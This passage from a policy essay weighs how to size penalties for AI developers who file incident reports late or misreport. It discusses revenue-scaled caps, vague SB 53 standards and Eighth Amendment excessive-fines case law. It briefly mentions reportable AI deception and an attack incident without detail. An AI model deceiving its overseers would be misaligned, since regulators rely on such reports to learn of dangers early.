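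Smaller developers have a stronger complaint about fixed daily penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up with $300 million of annual revenue could owe up to $40 million, or 13 percent of its revenue, for an incident report that was 40 days late. The state AI laws' penalties would not apply to it. A cap of 3 percent of revenue would limit its penalty to $9 million while still allowing large penalties for its biggest competitors. This is a good reason to vary penalties with company size rather than set a low cap for everyone.

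It is also unfair to impose a large penalty for breaking a rule that nobody can interpret with confidence. SB 53 requires developers to report deception only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and competent lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack met that standard. Governor Hochul raised the same concern when she complained that New York's original bill was too vague. A legislature could keep penalties low for reasonable mistakes of judgment and reserve high ones for deliberate lies and missed deadlines that a company plainly understood. Clearer definitions would later allow heavier penalties.

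A state can also deter more violations by detecting more of them, without raising the maximum penalty. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17. But even if such a unit raised the chance of punishment to 20 percent, the expected penalty for a first violation would be at most $200,000, so enforcement alone cannot deter a company that expects to gain millions.

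The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines limits how heavily American legislatures can fine misreporting. It has applied to the states since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). The most relevant case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), which also concerned a failure to report. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled that this would be grossly disproportional to the offense. The money was lawful, he owed it to a creditor, and his failure to report it had deprived the government only of information.

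An AI developer could argue that its late report did little harm. That would be reasonable for a routine summary filed a week late, but much weaker for a hidden test result, because the law requires such reports so that officials can learn of a danger before anyone dies. Courts judge the penalty actually imposed, so a high maximum is not unconstitutional merely because a judge could misuse it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it would force a court to impose at least $10 million for a harmless ten-day delay.

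The Supreme Court has not decided whether the federal ban on excessive fines protects corporations. Because California's courts consider a company's ability to pay, a penalty that rises with turnover would be easier to defend there than a fixed daily sum that could bankrupt a small developer.
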